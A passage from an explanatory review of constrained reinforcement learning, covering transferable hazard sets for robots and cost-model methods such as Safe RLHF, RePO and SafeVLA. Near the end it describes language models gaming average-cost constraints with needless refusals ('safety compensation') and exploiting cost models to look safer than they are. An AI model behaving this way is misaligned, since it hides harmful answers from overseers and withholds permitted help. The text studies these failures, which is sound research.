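Suppose stirring takes 12 steps, eight of them over the hob, and the robot loses 1 point per step and gains 20 for finishing. The return for stirring is 8. With a penalty weight of 3, the eight supposed violations reduce it to −16, whereas doing nothing for 12 steps scores −12, so the robot does nothing. A violation budget of 0 forbids stirring. A budget of 0.3 lets the robot stir in 0.3/8 of the episodes, or about one in 27.

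The opposite error occurs when the owner sends the robot to a high shelf where glasses stand near the edge. None of the training tasks involved this shelf, so nobody marked contact with the glasses as hazardous. The hazard set is *under-inclusive*, and the robot can knock a glass down without recording a violation.

An over-inclusive set is easier to notice than an under-inclusive one, because the owner sees that the robot has not stirred the soup. If the set omits broken glasses, $V$ stays at 0 when the robot breaks them, so by that measure it looks as safe as a robot that breaks none. This is a reason to mark too much rather than too little when in doubt, provided someone can remove a mark when a legitimate task requires it.

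Different ways of transferring safety knowledge between tasks risk different errors. A fixed instinct, guide or safety critic may keep the robot away from the hob after the owner has permitted stirring. It may also fail to react to the shelf, because its output is unreliable in situations unlike those it was trained on. Inferring hazards from a single demonstrated task risks including too much in the hazard set. Inferring one shared set from several tasks risks leaving out the hob if any of those tasks legitimately involves it.

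### New weights for familiar features

One way to let hazards vary is to describe every task in terms of the same features and give each task its own weights. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, do this for both rewards and safety. A policy's *successor features* are the expected sums of the features along its path,

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right],$$

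where $\phi$ is the list of features at one step and the path starts with action $a$ in state $s$. If $w_c$ is the list of cost weights for a task, the expected cost of the policy in that task is $\psi^{\pi} \cdot w_c$, the sum of each feature's total times its weight.

Suppose the kitchen robot has two known routes to the sink. One goes over the hob for three steps, and the other goes past an open knife drawer for two. Without discounting, their feature totals are (3, 0) and (0, 2). If only the hob is hazardous in a new task, the cost weights are (1, 0) and the routes cost 3 and 0. If only the drawer is hazardous, the weights are (0, 1) and the routes cost 0 and 2. The robot can calculate these costs before it moves. The Button task also fits this scheme, with one contact feature per button and a cost weight of 0 for the lit button.

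In a new task, the robot takes the action at each state with the best combination of expected reward and expected cost under any of the policies it has already learned. A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight on expected cost. Feng and colleagues estimate this multiplier by checking how the old policies would perform under the new task's weights. They prove that the loss from transfer is small if the estimates are accurate and some old task has similar reward weights, a similar multiplier, and similar cost weights when scaled by the multipliers.

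The theory requires the transition dynamics to be the same in every task and some policy to satisfy the constraint. Estimating the multiplier also requires a mixture of the old policies to satisfy the constraint. If every old route passes the hob and a new task forbids passing it, no mixture will. The method also risks under-inclusion. If the list of features does not include glasses, no choice of weights can make breaking them count as a violation.

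Although the theory lets cost weights vary between tasks, the experiments kept the hazards fixed. In a grid of four rooms, 128 tasks differed in the rewards for picking up objects, but the traps stayed in place. In a task based on Safety Gym, one of two buttons stood inside a trap, and only the rewards for the buttons changed. A simulated arm had to reach different points among six unsafe circles that never moved. The results therefore concern how avoidance transfers between tasks that share a hazard set, as in the experiments with instincts and guides.

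Within that limit, the method generally had the fewest failures among the transfer methods and collected more reward as it saw more tasks. CPO, which learned each task from scratch, needed about 350,000 steps to find a safe policy for the arm, but each task allowed only 100,000. In the four rooms, estimating the multiplier led to fewer failures than ignoring costs or adding them to the reward at a fixed weight of 1. Most of the remaining failures there seem to have come from random exploration, since they almost stopped when Feng and colleagues switched it off after task 64.

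The arm experiment also shows what happens when a task conflicts with a fixed hazard set. The coordinates put two of the four training goals and four of the eight test goals at the centre of an unsafe circle. An arm that rests on such a goal incurs a cost of 0.1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, this adds up to 1, which is ten times the limit. If the arm stops at the edge of the circle, 0.06 units away, its reward per step falls from 1 to 0.76. Stopping there is right if the circle is dangerous, but it would be an over-inclusion error if the new task were the equivalent of stirring the soup.

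### Learning from many tasks how to start the next one

Successor features help little if the new task also changes how the robot moves. *Meta-learning*, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can learn the next one quickly, allows more to differ between tasks. In *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024) consider tasks that arrive one at a time. The tasks share only their states and actions, and each has its own rewards, costs, limits and rules of movement.

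Within each task, the agent uses an existing algorithm, CRPO, which raises the return while the constraints hold and otherwise reduces one of the costs that exceed their limits. Between tasks, a second algorithm uses the finished policies to choose a better starting policy and learning rate for the next task. Suppose the best policy for each task becomes known once the task is over. Khattar and colleagues then prove that after $T$ tasks, with $M$ updates in each, the average excess over the limits is at most of the order of

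$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T} + D^2}.$$

$D^2$ measures how far the best policies for the individual tasks are, on average, from the single starting policy that suits them best. If all tasks have the same best policy, $D^2$ is 0 and, leaving out constant factors, the second square root falls from 0.21 after 100 tasks to 0.08 after 1,000. Suppose instead that half the tasks require the kitchen robot to reach over the hob and half require it to turn away. At this decision, the best starting policy chooses each action with probability 1/2, and $D^2$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Over the same range, the square root falls only from 0.86 to 0.84, so practising on more tasks hardly helps.

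$D^2$ compares the tasks' best policies, not their hazard sets. A shared hazard set is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of transfer to work, because tasks with different hazard sets can have the same best route and tasks with the same hazard set can require opposite routes.

The bound has two weaknesses as a safety guarantee. First, it limits an average across tasks, so good results in one task can offset bad results in another. If the limit is five violations per episode in each of two kitchens and the robot averages nine in one and one in the other, the average excess is zero. Second, the proof requires the starting policy to give every action in every state some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1 per cent, a robot that spends 100 steps beside the hob has at least a 63 per cent chance of reaching over it, even where this is forbidden. Khattar and colleagues leave methods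 with no violations to future work.

They tested the approach on four simulated problems, including Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes, and Acrobot, a swinging arm with two links. On Frozen Lake and Acrobot, when the tasks differed a lot, their method reached higher returns and fewer violations sooner than the alternatives. On Acrobot, a policy taken from one earlier task also earned high rewards but did not satisfy both constraints. Averaging the earlier policies worked badly even when the tasks were similar. Reusing a finished policy is therefore risky without checking which constraints it was trained under.

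### When constraints drift

Suppose the owner rearranges the kitchen a little each week. No single starting policy stays suitable, so Khattar and colleagues also compare their method with a sequence of starting policies that changes over time. Apart from estimation errors, the resulting bound depends on the smaller of two measures of drift. One is the sum of the distances between successive policies in the sequence, and the other is the sum of the squares of those distances. A hundred changes of 0.01 give totals of 1 and 0.01, whereas a single change of 1 gives 1 for both. Gradual drift is therefore much easier to follow than a sudden change of the same total size.

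This covers only changes between tasks, because the costs and limits stay fixed while the agent learns any one task. Khattar and colleagues name non-stationary environments as a topic for further work. If the owner puts up a new shelf of glasses overnight, the robot's starting policy will still reflect the kitchen without it.

A hazard can move without the constraint drifting, however. The gremlins in Safety Gym move all the time, but the rule against touching them stays the same and the robot can sense where they are. Drift becomes a problem when the hazard set changes in ways the robot cannot observe. A better sensor or a visible marker may often help more than a better learning algorithm.

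### What if the robot does not know which task it faces?

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, object that most earlier safe meta-learning methods limit costs only in expectation, so the agent may still violate the requirement in particular states. They want the agent to avoid violations at every step with high probability, even when it doesn't know the task. They add a *belief* to the state in place of the unknown task. The belief gives the probability of each possible task, and the agent updates it as it observes rewards and safety signals.

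Let $Q(s,b,a)$ be the highest chance of never committing a violation after taking action $a$ in physical state $s$ with belief $b$. In the notation used here, it satisfies

$$Q(s,b,a) = \big(1-h_z(s)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',b',a')\right],$$

where $b'$ is the belief after the next observation. The agent does not know $z$, but Li and colleagues assume that it always observes whether its current state is safe.

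Suppose the kitchen robot is beside the hob and assigns probability 0.8 to the task being stirring and 0.2 to it being wiping the worktop. If it reaches over the hob immediately, it has a 20 per cent chance of a violation. But suppose it can first pick up a spoon, which earns a reward only if the task is stirring. Whether it receives the reward shows which task it has, so it can avoid all violations by reaching over the hob only if the task is stirring. Once the task is known, reaching over the hob has a safety value of 1 or 0 instead of 0.8.

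This makes gathering information part of safety. Gathering information works only if a harmless observation can distinguish the tasks. If the first evidence against reaching over the hob is the violation itself, the robot must accept the risk or give up stirring. The robot's belief must also include the true task. If it includes only stirring and wiping, updating it will never reveal that the glasses on the shelf are a hazard.

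As with the undiscounted safety critics, repeated updates of the recursion need not converge to a single solution, so Li and colleagues again use a discount. The discounted value is the probability of avoiding violations in an episode that ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this value is about 0.87 even when a violation is certain to happen 200 steps later. The exact theory also assumes finite sets of states, actions and tasks. Exact beliefs are generally too hard to compute in complex problems, so the practical algorithm replaces them with a neural network's summary of recent experience.

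*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) gives each task its own constraint and allows violations in a simulator, but not while the agent adapts to a new task in the real world. Its tasks can also differ in friction or in the damping of a robot's joints. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent adapts to a new task without changing its network's parameters, and the paper reports that it satisfies safety constraints even on tasks that differ substantially from those in training. This would be important evidence that such methods can work on unfamiliar tasks, but it would not necessarily show that an agent can recognise a new kind of hazard, because tasks can differ in layout or rewards while the kind of hazard stays the same.

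### Hazards that depend on history

Whether a state is hazardous can also depend on what happened earlier. The kitchen robot may touch the salad unless it has just handled raw chicken without washing its gripper afterward. If the state contains only the positions of the gripper and the food, the same state is safe in one episode and hazardous in another. The designer can fix this by adding a bit to the state that records whether the gripper is contaminated.

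Sometimes the record has to be much longer. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, use rules such as forbidding a robot to spend more than 15 per cent of the last 20 steps outside a safety zone, so a fourth step outside is a violation. A state that records whether the robot was outside the zone at each of the 20 steps has to distinguish $2^{20}$, or about a million, histories for every current situation. Storing the times of the last few steps outside the zone is enough, but a designer has to know the rule to choose that record.

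Low and Kumar therefore learn the record from examples. Each example is a run, or part of one, with a single label, "safe" or "unsafe". A recurrent neural network processes the run step by step and keeps a short summary of what has happened so far. It estimates the probability that each step is safe, given the current state, the action and the summary. The product of these probabilities is the estimated chance that the whole run is safe. The agent also receives the summary as an input, so it can act more cautiously after a risky history.

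Because the probabilities of safety at each step multiply, a long run is likely to be safe only if each step is very likely to be safe. If a run has 1,000 steps and each is safe with probability 0.999, the whole run is safe with probability about 0.37. Raising the whole run's probability to 0.9 requires a probability of about 0.9999 at each step.

Low and Kumar required at least 90 per cent of runs to be safe. During training they replaced this requirement with a stricter one on the average logarithm of the estimated safety probabilities. If the network assigns a safety probability of 1 to 95 per cent of runs and 0.01 to the rest, the ordinary average is about 0.95, above the target of 0.9, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.79. The stricter version worked much better. An agent that used the original requirement to adjust its Lagrange multiplier failed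 to reach the target on any of the tasks from MuJoCo and Bullet Safety Gym, two sets of simulated robot problems.

The version with the stricter requirement and the summary learned safe policies on these tasks. It beat a version without the summary on two walking or hopping tasks and on one where a car drives in circles. The agent without the summary still did reasonably well on most of the other tasks. Low and Kumar suggest that this agent can learn which current states tend to follow an unsafe history. For example, a robot that is moving fast now was probably moving fast a moment ago. This would be less likely to work for the raw chicken, because a contaminated gripper may look the same as a clean one.

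The method needed a lot of data. Low and Kumar collected about 400,000 runs per task from an agent that learned without any safety constraint, and labelled them using a script with the rule built in. The trained network classified between 97 and 99 per cent of runs correctly. A person who took ten seconds per run would need more than 1,100 hours to label the runs for one task. The unconstrained agent would also have committed many violations while producing the examples, so this stage should be run in a simulator.

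### Hazards that nobody has specified

A person may recognize an unsafe run without being able to specify a cost for each step, let alone a violation budget. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, try to learn both from labels on whole runs. Their first model estimates a cost for each step and one overall budget, but many combinations of costs and budget fit the same labels. In episodes of 100 steps, for example, adding 1 to the cost of every step and 100 to the budget leaves every prediction unchanged. In tests, this model often failed to produce safe policies.

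Their second model, called TraCeS when combined with reinforcement learning, estimates after each step the probability that a run is still safe. Each step's score is the probability after the step divided by the probability before it. If the estimate goes from 0.98 to 0.95 and then to 0.10, the two steps have scores of about 0.97 and 0.11, so the model attributes most of the drop to the second step. The agent then learns under a constraint on the sum of the logarithms of these scores, which an ordinary Lagrangian method can handle.

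Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks without giving it the true budget of 25 violations per episode. They compared it with PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the costs and the budget, and with RLSF, an earlier method that learns costs from labels on runs but must be given the budget. Each result below gives the return, then the average number of violations.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | RLSF | TraCeS | Labels used by RLSF / TraCeS |
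|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 43.2 / 16.2 | 3,244 / 5,830 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 17.4 / 11.3 | 7,479 / 4,005 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,373 / 22.4 | 4,349 / 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,578 / 20.4 | 1,611 / 17.1 | 6,690 / 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 | 15,227 / 5,735 |

TraCeS kept the average number of violations below 25 on all 12 tasks, which is impressive given that it had to infer the budget. Low and Kumar describe its returns as close to those of PPO-Lagrangian. That seems generous for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where its returns were 21 and 18 per cent lower. TraCeS is also meant to keep 90 per cent of runs within the budget, and an average of 24.1 violations on Walker2d doesn't show whether it did.

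The labels limit what the model can learn about danger. With a limit of 25 violations, a run with 24 is labelled safe and one with 26 unsafe, so the model attributes most of the danger to the steps around where the total passes 25. This is useful for staying within that limit, but if a new task allowed only five violations, the model would predict little danger from the first few.

As in the earlier study, a script supplied the labels. People would be less consistent, and they might judge a run by its worst moment rather than by a total. At ten seconds per run, 5,830 labels would take a person about 16 hours, which is practical for a single task. However, Low and Kumar pre-trained their models on labelled segments from an existing dataset, and a designer with an unusual robot may not have one. The experiments show that an agent can learn an unstated requirement from labels, but they did not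 carry a learned constraint from one task to another, so they do not show that the agent can reuse it as a hazard set.

### Do constraints only move the specification problem?

All these methods are relevant to the objection, mentioned at the start, that constraints only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost function. A badly written cost function can leave out some kinds of harm and can accidentally encourage others.

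Ray and colleagues replied that designers can learn costs from human judgements, and conjectured that prohibitions are easier to learn and to transfer than goals. They argued that a learner generally needs less data when it uses the structure of a problem, because it searches a smaller and more useful set of possibilities. They regarded the division into things to do and things not to do as such a structure.

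Low and Kumar's work supports the first part of the reply, since they learned constraints from labels on runs alone. With costs learned from labels, nobody has to write a correct rule, but the labeller still has to recognise violations. That is often easier, but it doesn't remove the problem, because a person who never sees the broken glass will label the run as safe.

There is less evidence that separation makes the requirement itself easier to learn. Feng and colleagues found fewer failures when they adjusted the penalty for violations separately for each task than when they added costs to the reward at a fixed weight. Their agent received correct cost signals throughout, so the comparison supports separating cost from reward once the hazards are specified, but does not test whether separation makes hazards easier to specify. A direct test would give two learners the same human judgements,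 let one learn a single reward and the other a reward and a constraint, and compare them on new tasks.

The claim about transfer holds for only some prohibitions. The Button task in Ray and colleagues' own benchmark is an exception. Even their example of a rule against striking a human needs qualifying, since a physiotherapy robot has to press on a patient's body, and what counts as injury depends on the treatment. Stating the rule as "do not injure anyone" keeps it the same across tasks, but the robot then has to work out which contacts cause injury in each one. More general wording covers more tasks but makes violations harder to recognise.

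Constraints therefore move part of the specification problem, but moving it can still be worthwhile. If ten tasks share a hazard, the designer specifies it once instead of ten times, and one correction fixes all ten. But if the designer forgets to include the glasses, the robot is free to break them in every task, so a shared hazard set deserves more careful checking than the reward for any single task.

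## How is the formulation used to train language models and instruction-following robots?

Researchers can usually recognise a harmful chatbot answer, but they can't write a rule that identifies every harmful answer. Several groups have therefore learned the safety signal from human labels and used it in a constrained problem like the one Ray and colleagues proposed for robots.

A language model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a token, and the episode ends when the response is complete. A harmful response is a violation. There is no exact check for harmful text like the one a simulator uses to tell whether a robot is inside a circle, so a second neural network, the *cost model*, estimates how harmful the response is. This estimate replaces the hazard indicator.

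The cost model scores each response once, after the last token, so an episode contains at most one violation. With a binary indicator, the expected violation return $V$ therefore equals the violation probability, as it did for Geibel and Wysotzki's error states. A violation budget of 0.02 would mean that at most 2 per cent of responses are harmful. In practice, cost models produce graded scores, and averaging them causes a problem that averaging 0s and 1s would not.

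### How Safe RLHF learns the cost

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the instruction better, but a refusal is safer. An annotator choosing between them must weigh instruction-following against safety.

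Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two judgements. Their annotators first labelled each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train the cost model $C$, which minimises

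$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C_1 - C_2)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_1 C_1) + \log\sigma(s_2 C_2)\big].$$

Here $C_1$ is the cost of the more harmful response in a pair and $C_2$ the cost of the other. The label $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The first term pushes the more harmful response's cost above the other's. The second term pushes the costs of harmful responses above 0 and those of harmless ones below 0. $\sigma(C)$ is roughly the estimated probability that an annotator would label the response harmful. A cost of 0 corresponds to 50 per cent, a cost of −3 to about 5 per cent, and a cost of 5 to more than 99 per cent.

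Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they constrained the average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0.$$

In this formula $d$ is a safety margin, not a budget. They set it to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the next two, so the average cost then had to be at most −3. A Lagrange multiplier sets the price of harm, as in the robot experiments, but its logarithm changes at each update:

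$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] + d\big).$$

In the second round, $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.04. An average cost of −1 exceeds the limit by 2, so the update raises $\lambda$ by about 4 per cent, to 0.52.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. In each of three rounds, they collected new labels and trained new reward and cost models before training the language model. From the second round, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. According to human labels, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 per cent for Alpaca-7B to 2.45 per cent for the final model. Human judges also rated the final model as much more helpful than the original.

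They also compared this method with a fixed penalty on the cost, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. The moderate weights of 1 and 2 still gave smaller improvements than the adjustable multiplier.

Another of their experiments comes close to testing whether separating costs from rewards makes a requirement easier to learn. They took the responses from the first round, asked annotators for a single overall preference, and trained a model in the conventional way. It became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. Annotators also agreed with one another less often on the overall preference (61.65 per cent) than on helpfulness (69.00 per cent) or safety (66.53 per cent). These results support Ray and colleagues' case for separation, although the experiment covered only one round and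 used GPT-4 as the judge.

### Can very safe answers make up for harmful ones?

Suppose a language model answers ten prompts. Seven answers have a cost of −5 and three have a cost of 10. The average cost is $(-35 + 30)/10 = -0.5$, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though three answers are harmful.

A stricter limit doesn't necessarily help. If the limit is −3, the model can replace its seven safe answers with blunt refusals, each with a cost of −9. The average cost falls to $(-63 + 30)/10 = -3.3$, which meets the limit, but the three harmful answers are unchanged and the other seven are less useful. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this *safety compensation* in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024).

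Refusals can offset harmful answers because the cost has no lower limit. If one first converts each cost into a probability of harm with $\sigma$, the average stays at about 30 per cent after the refusals, because an answer that was almost certainly harmless can't become much safer. Binary labels also prevent this offsetting. If each harmful answer counts as 1 and the budget is 0.2 per answer, three harmful answers out of ten exceed the budget, however many of the other seven prompts the model refuses.

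As with the workshop robot's two shelves, the model can still use the budget on the violations that earn the most reward. If one of the three harmful answers gives detailed instructions for making a bomb and scores highest for helpfulness, the highest-reward policy within the budget still gives that answer and refuses one of the other two prompts.

Adding harmless prompts allows more violations within the same budget, just as adding harmless deliveries did for the workshop robot. If the designer adds ten requests for recipes, the model can again give all three harmful answers. Dai and colleagues included prompts unrelated to safety and changed the mix between rounds, so their limits of 0 and −3 applied to averages over different sets of prompts.

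### Penalising each harmful answer separately

Peng and colleagues' remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), sets negative costs to zero before averaging, much as Xiong and colleagues did for robots. If $R$ is the reward for helpfulness, the language model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R - \lambda\max\{C, 0\}\big],$$

apart from a term that keeps it close to its starting point. In the example, the average of $\max\{C,0\}$ is 3 whether the safe answers cost −5 or −9, so only changing the harmful answers can reduce the penalty. During training, RePO ignores the cost of an answer that is already safe and tries only to make it more helpful. For a harmful answer, it weighs helpfulness against the cost.

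The weight $\lambda$ can only rise, as with a violation budget of zero, so Peng and colleagues cap it at 15 for one model and 80 for another. At the cap it acts as a fixed penalty, which a harmful answer can still outweigh if it is helpful enough.

They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which also constrains the average cost but doesn't use reinforcement learning. Safe RLHF and RePO used the cost model in the table during training. Most of the responses GPT-4o judged were to prompts from other datasets.

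| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
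| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost well below the limit of 0, yet the same cost model classified 23 per cent of its responses as harmful, because low-cost responses compensated for the harmful ones in the average. With RePO, the share of harmful responses was less than 9 per cent. RePO also made both models slightly more helpful, as scored by the reward model, while Safe RLHF made both less helpful. The Alpaca comparison uses the first-round Safe RLHF model, not the third-round model with 2.45 per cent harmful responses.

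In another experiment, Peng and colleagues chose training prompts on which Alpaca's average cost already met the limit, although nearly half its responses were harmful. By the end of training, about a third of the responses in each batch were still harmful with Safe RLHF, but only a few were with RePO. The two methods differ mainly in how they treat negative costs, so this is good evidence that the average constraint caused the difference.

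### Limits beyond the average

Other researchers have kept Safe RLHF's two models but changed the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint, and uses statistical methods to provide such a guarantee. The guarantee protects against unrepresentative samples, but if the constraint is still on the average cost, a model can satisfy it with certainty and still give harmful answers, because low-cost answers offset them.

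*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a different approach called RAD, also from 2026, which constrains the whole distribution of costs through a *dominance* condition. In the usual sense of dominance, the new model would be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given cost level. If 5 per cent of the reference model's answers have a cost above 0, at most 5 per cent of the new model's answers may have one, however safe the rest are. A condition on the overall distribution would still not restrict which prompts receive the harmful answers.

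The 2026 paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its response. A developer could therefore change the balance without retraining, but LARA would still trade reward against cost.

### Robots that follow instructions

A *vision-language-action model* receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such a model under constraints on violations. Their simulated robot moves through furnished homes and has to find an object, pick one up, or do both.

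Zhang and colleagues define violations with yes-or-no conditions. Some conditions concern a single state and action, such as getting stuck in a narrow corner or touching dangerous equipment like a lit stove. Others depend on a sequence of events, such as hitting an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see, or knocking a knife off the edge of a table. A violation of the first kind counts as 1 at the step where it happens. A violation of the second kind counts as 1 at the last step of the sequence, although an earlier movement may have caused it. They leave it to future work to assign the blame more precisely.

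In this formulation, the reward depends on the instruction but the costs don't, so all instructions share one hazard set. This works for finding and picking up objects, but it would cause trouble if someone asked the robot to turn off the stove.

The table compares their method, which uses Lagrange multipliers, with FLaRe (an earlier method without safety constraints) and a variant of FLaRe with a modified reward. Each cell gives the success rate and then the average cost per episode.

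| Task | SafeVLA | FLaRe | FLaRe-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 86.5% / 1.85 | 82.2% / 12.36 | 75.0% / 4.76 |
| Pick up an object | 92.8% / 0.37 | 91.2% / 7.08 | 91.8% / 7.50 |
| Find and pick up | 63.7% / 8.08 | 60.5% / 43.36 | 45.0% / 18.19 |

Zhang and colleagues report 83.58 per cent less cost than FLaRe. This figure matches the reduction in the sum of the three costs, so it mostly reflects the hardest task. They also report a 3.85 per cent gain in success, or about three percentage points on average. The robot therefore became much safer without becoming less capable, which rarely happened in Safety Gym. But it was still not safe, as it committed about eight violations per episode on the hardest task.

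A robot can also commit violations while successfully completing a task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tested existing robot models for violations such as excessive contact and disturbing nearby objects. Fifteen models completed more than 90 per cent of their tabletop tasks, but 18 to 28 per cent of their episodes were unsafe. On a set of kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 per cent of successful runs included at least one violation.

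*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) replaces the sum of costs with the smallest safety margin on the path ahead, using the recursion described earlier for signed distance. If the learned safety value indicates that the robot can stay safe, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise it uses only the safety value, so a large reward can't outweigh danger at that moment.

The method needs a graded margin, which a camera doesn't provide, so Tayal and Nambi have a vision-language model answer questions about each image, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. They combine the scores and calibrate them against one label per episode, which records only whether anything unsafe happened.

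On the task of finding and picking up an object, ShieldVLA had an average cost of 5.50 and a success rate of 49 per cent, compared with 8.98 and 34 per cent for SafeVLA. These success rates count only runs that reached the goal without a violation, which probably explains why SafeVLA's rate is so far below the 63.7 per cent reported in its own study. Across five environments, Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57 per cent relative to SafeVLA, but the results in their table give a reduction of about 48 per cent if each environment counts equally.

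They also replaced the graded margin with a binary signal for collisions, changing nothing else. They conclude that task performance collapsed in three of four environments, but their figures are more mixed. With the binary signal, a wheeled robot's success rate fell from 54 to 31 per cent, and its average cost fell from 6.90 to 2.80. Both measures also fell for a robot arm. When the task was to find and pick up an object, the success rate rose from 49 to 60 per cent and the cost rose from 5.50 to 7.14. The two signals gave similar results on the remaining task. The graded signal therefore made the robots less cautious in two environments, where they succeeded more often but committed more violations.

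*SafeDojo* (2026) addresses violations during training. It uses a video model to predict what the camera would see after each possible action, and estimates progress and collision risk from these predictions. The robot can then learn from imagined collisions, provided the predictions are accurate.

### When the indicator is itself a model

Whether a text is harmful depends on who reads it and why. A nurse and a person in crisis might both ask which dose of a painkiller is dangerous, and the same answer could be useful to one and deadly to the other. If an earlier message shows who is asking, that message is part of the state, and a cost model that reads the whole conversation can use it. Safe RLHF, however, covers only conversations with a single prompt and response. If nothing in the conversation shows who is asking, no function of the state can distinguish the two cases, so the designer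 has to decide how much risk to accept across everyone who might ask.

*Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) handles context with a small state machine that tracks what has happened so far. In a game modelled on Minecraft, lava is forbidden until the agent has collected wood and visited a workbench, where it could build a bridge. The paper also tests the approach in fine-tuning a language model. A designer writes each state machine by hand, which is practical for a rule about lava but much harder for rules covering every context in which a medical answer could be dangerous.

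Cost models also make mistakes. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, classified 85.83 per cent of test responses correctly. Suppose a language model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, and a cost model correctly classifies 86 per cent of the harmful answers and 86 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags 86 harmful answers and 126 harmless ones, so the measured violation rate is 21 per cent when the true rate is 10. If training then eliminates every flagged answer, the measured rate falls to 0, but 14 harmful answers remain and the language model has stopped giving 126 harmless ones.

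The real outcome could be worse, because training rewards the language model for producing answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. Peng and colleagues adjusted the scale of the rewards and costs partly to stop their language models from producing meaningless text that scored well. Their results also suggest that training against a cost model can make a language model look safer than it is. Among the models based on Alpaca, the cost model used to train Safe RLHF's model rated it safer than SACPO's, but GPT-4o rated it less safe. Differences in the prompts may explain some of this disagreement. Both ranked RePO first, so its advantage is unlikely to come only from exploiting the cost model.

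Dai and colleagues train a new cost model in each round, which is a partial defence because annotators can label the kinds of answers that the latest language model has learned to give. The first cost model classified 95.62 per cent of its test responses correctly, but the second, which also had to handle prompts written to provoke harmful answers, classified only 84.54 per cent correctly. The designer therefore has to keep paying for new labels as the language model changes, whereas a simulator can check the boundary of a circle on the floor at no extra cost.
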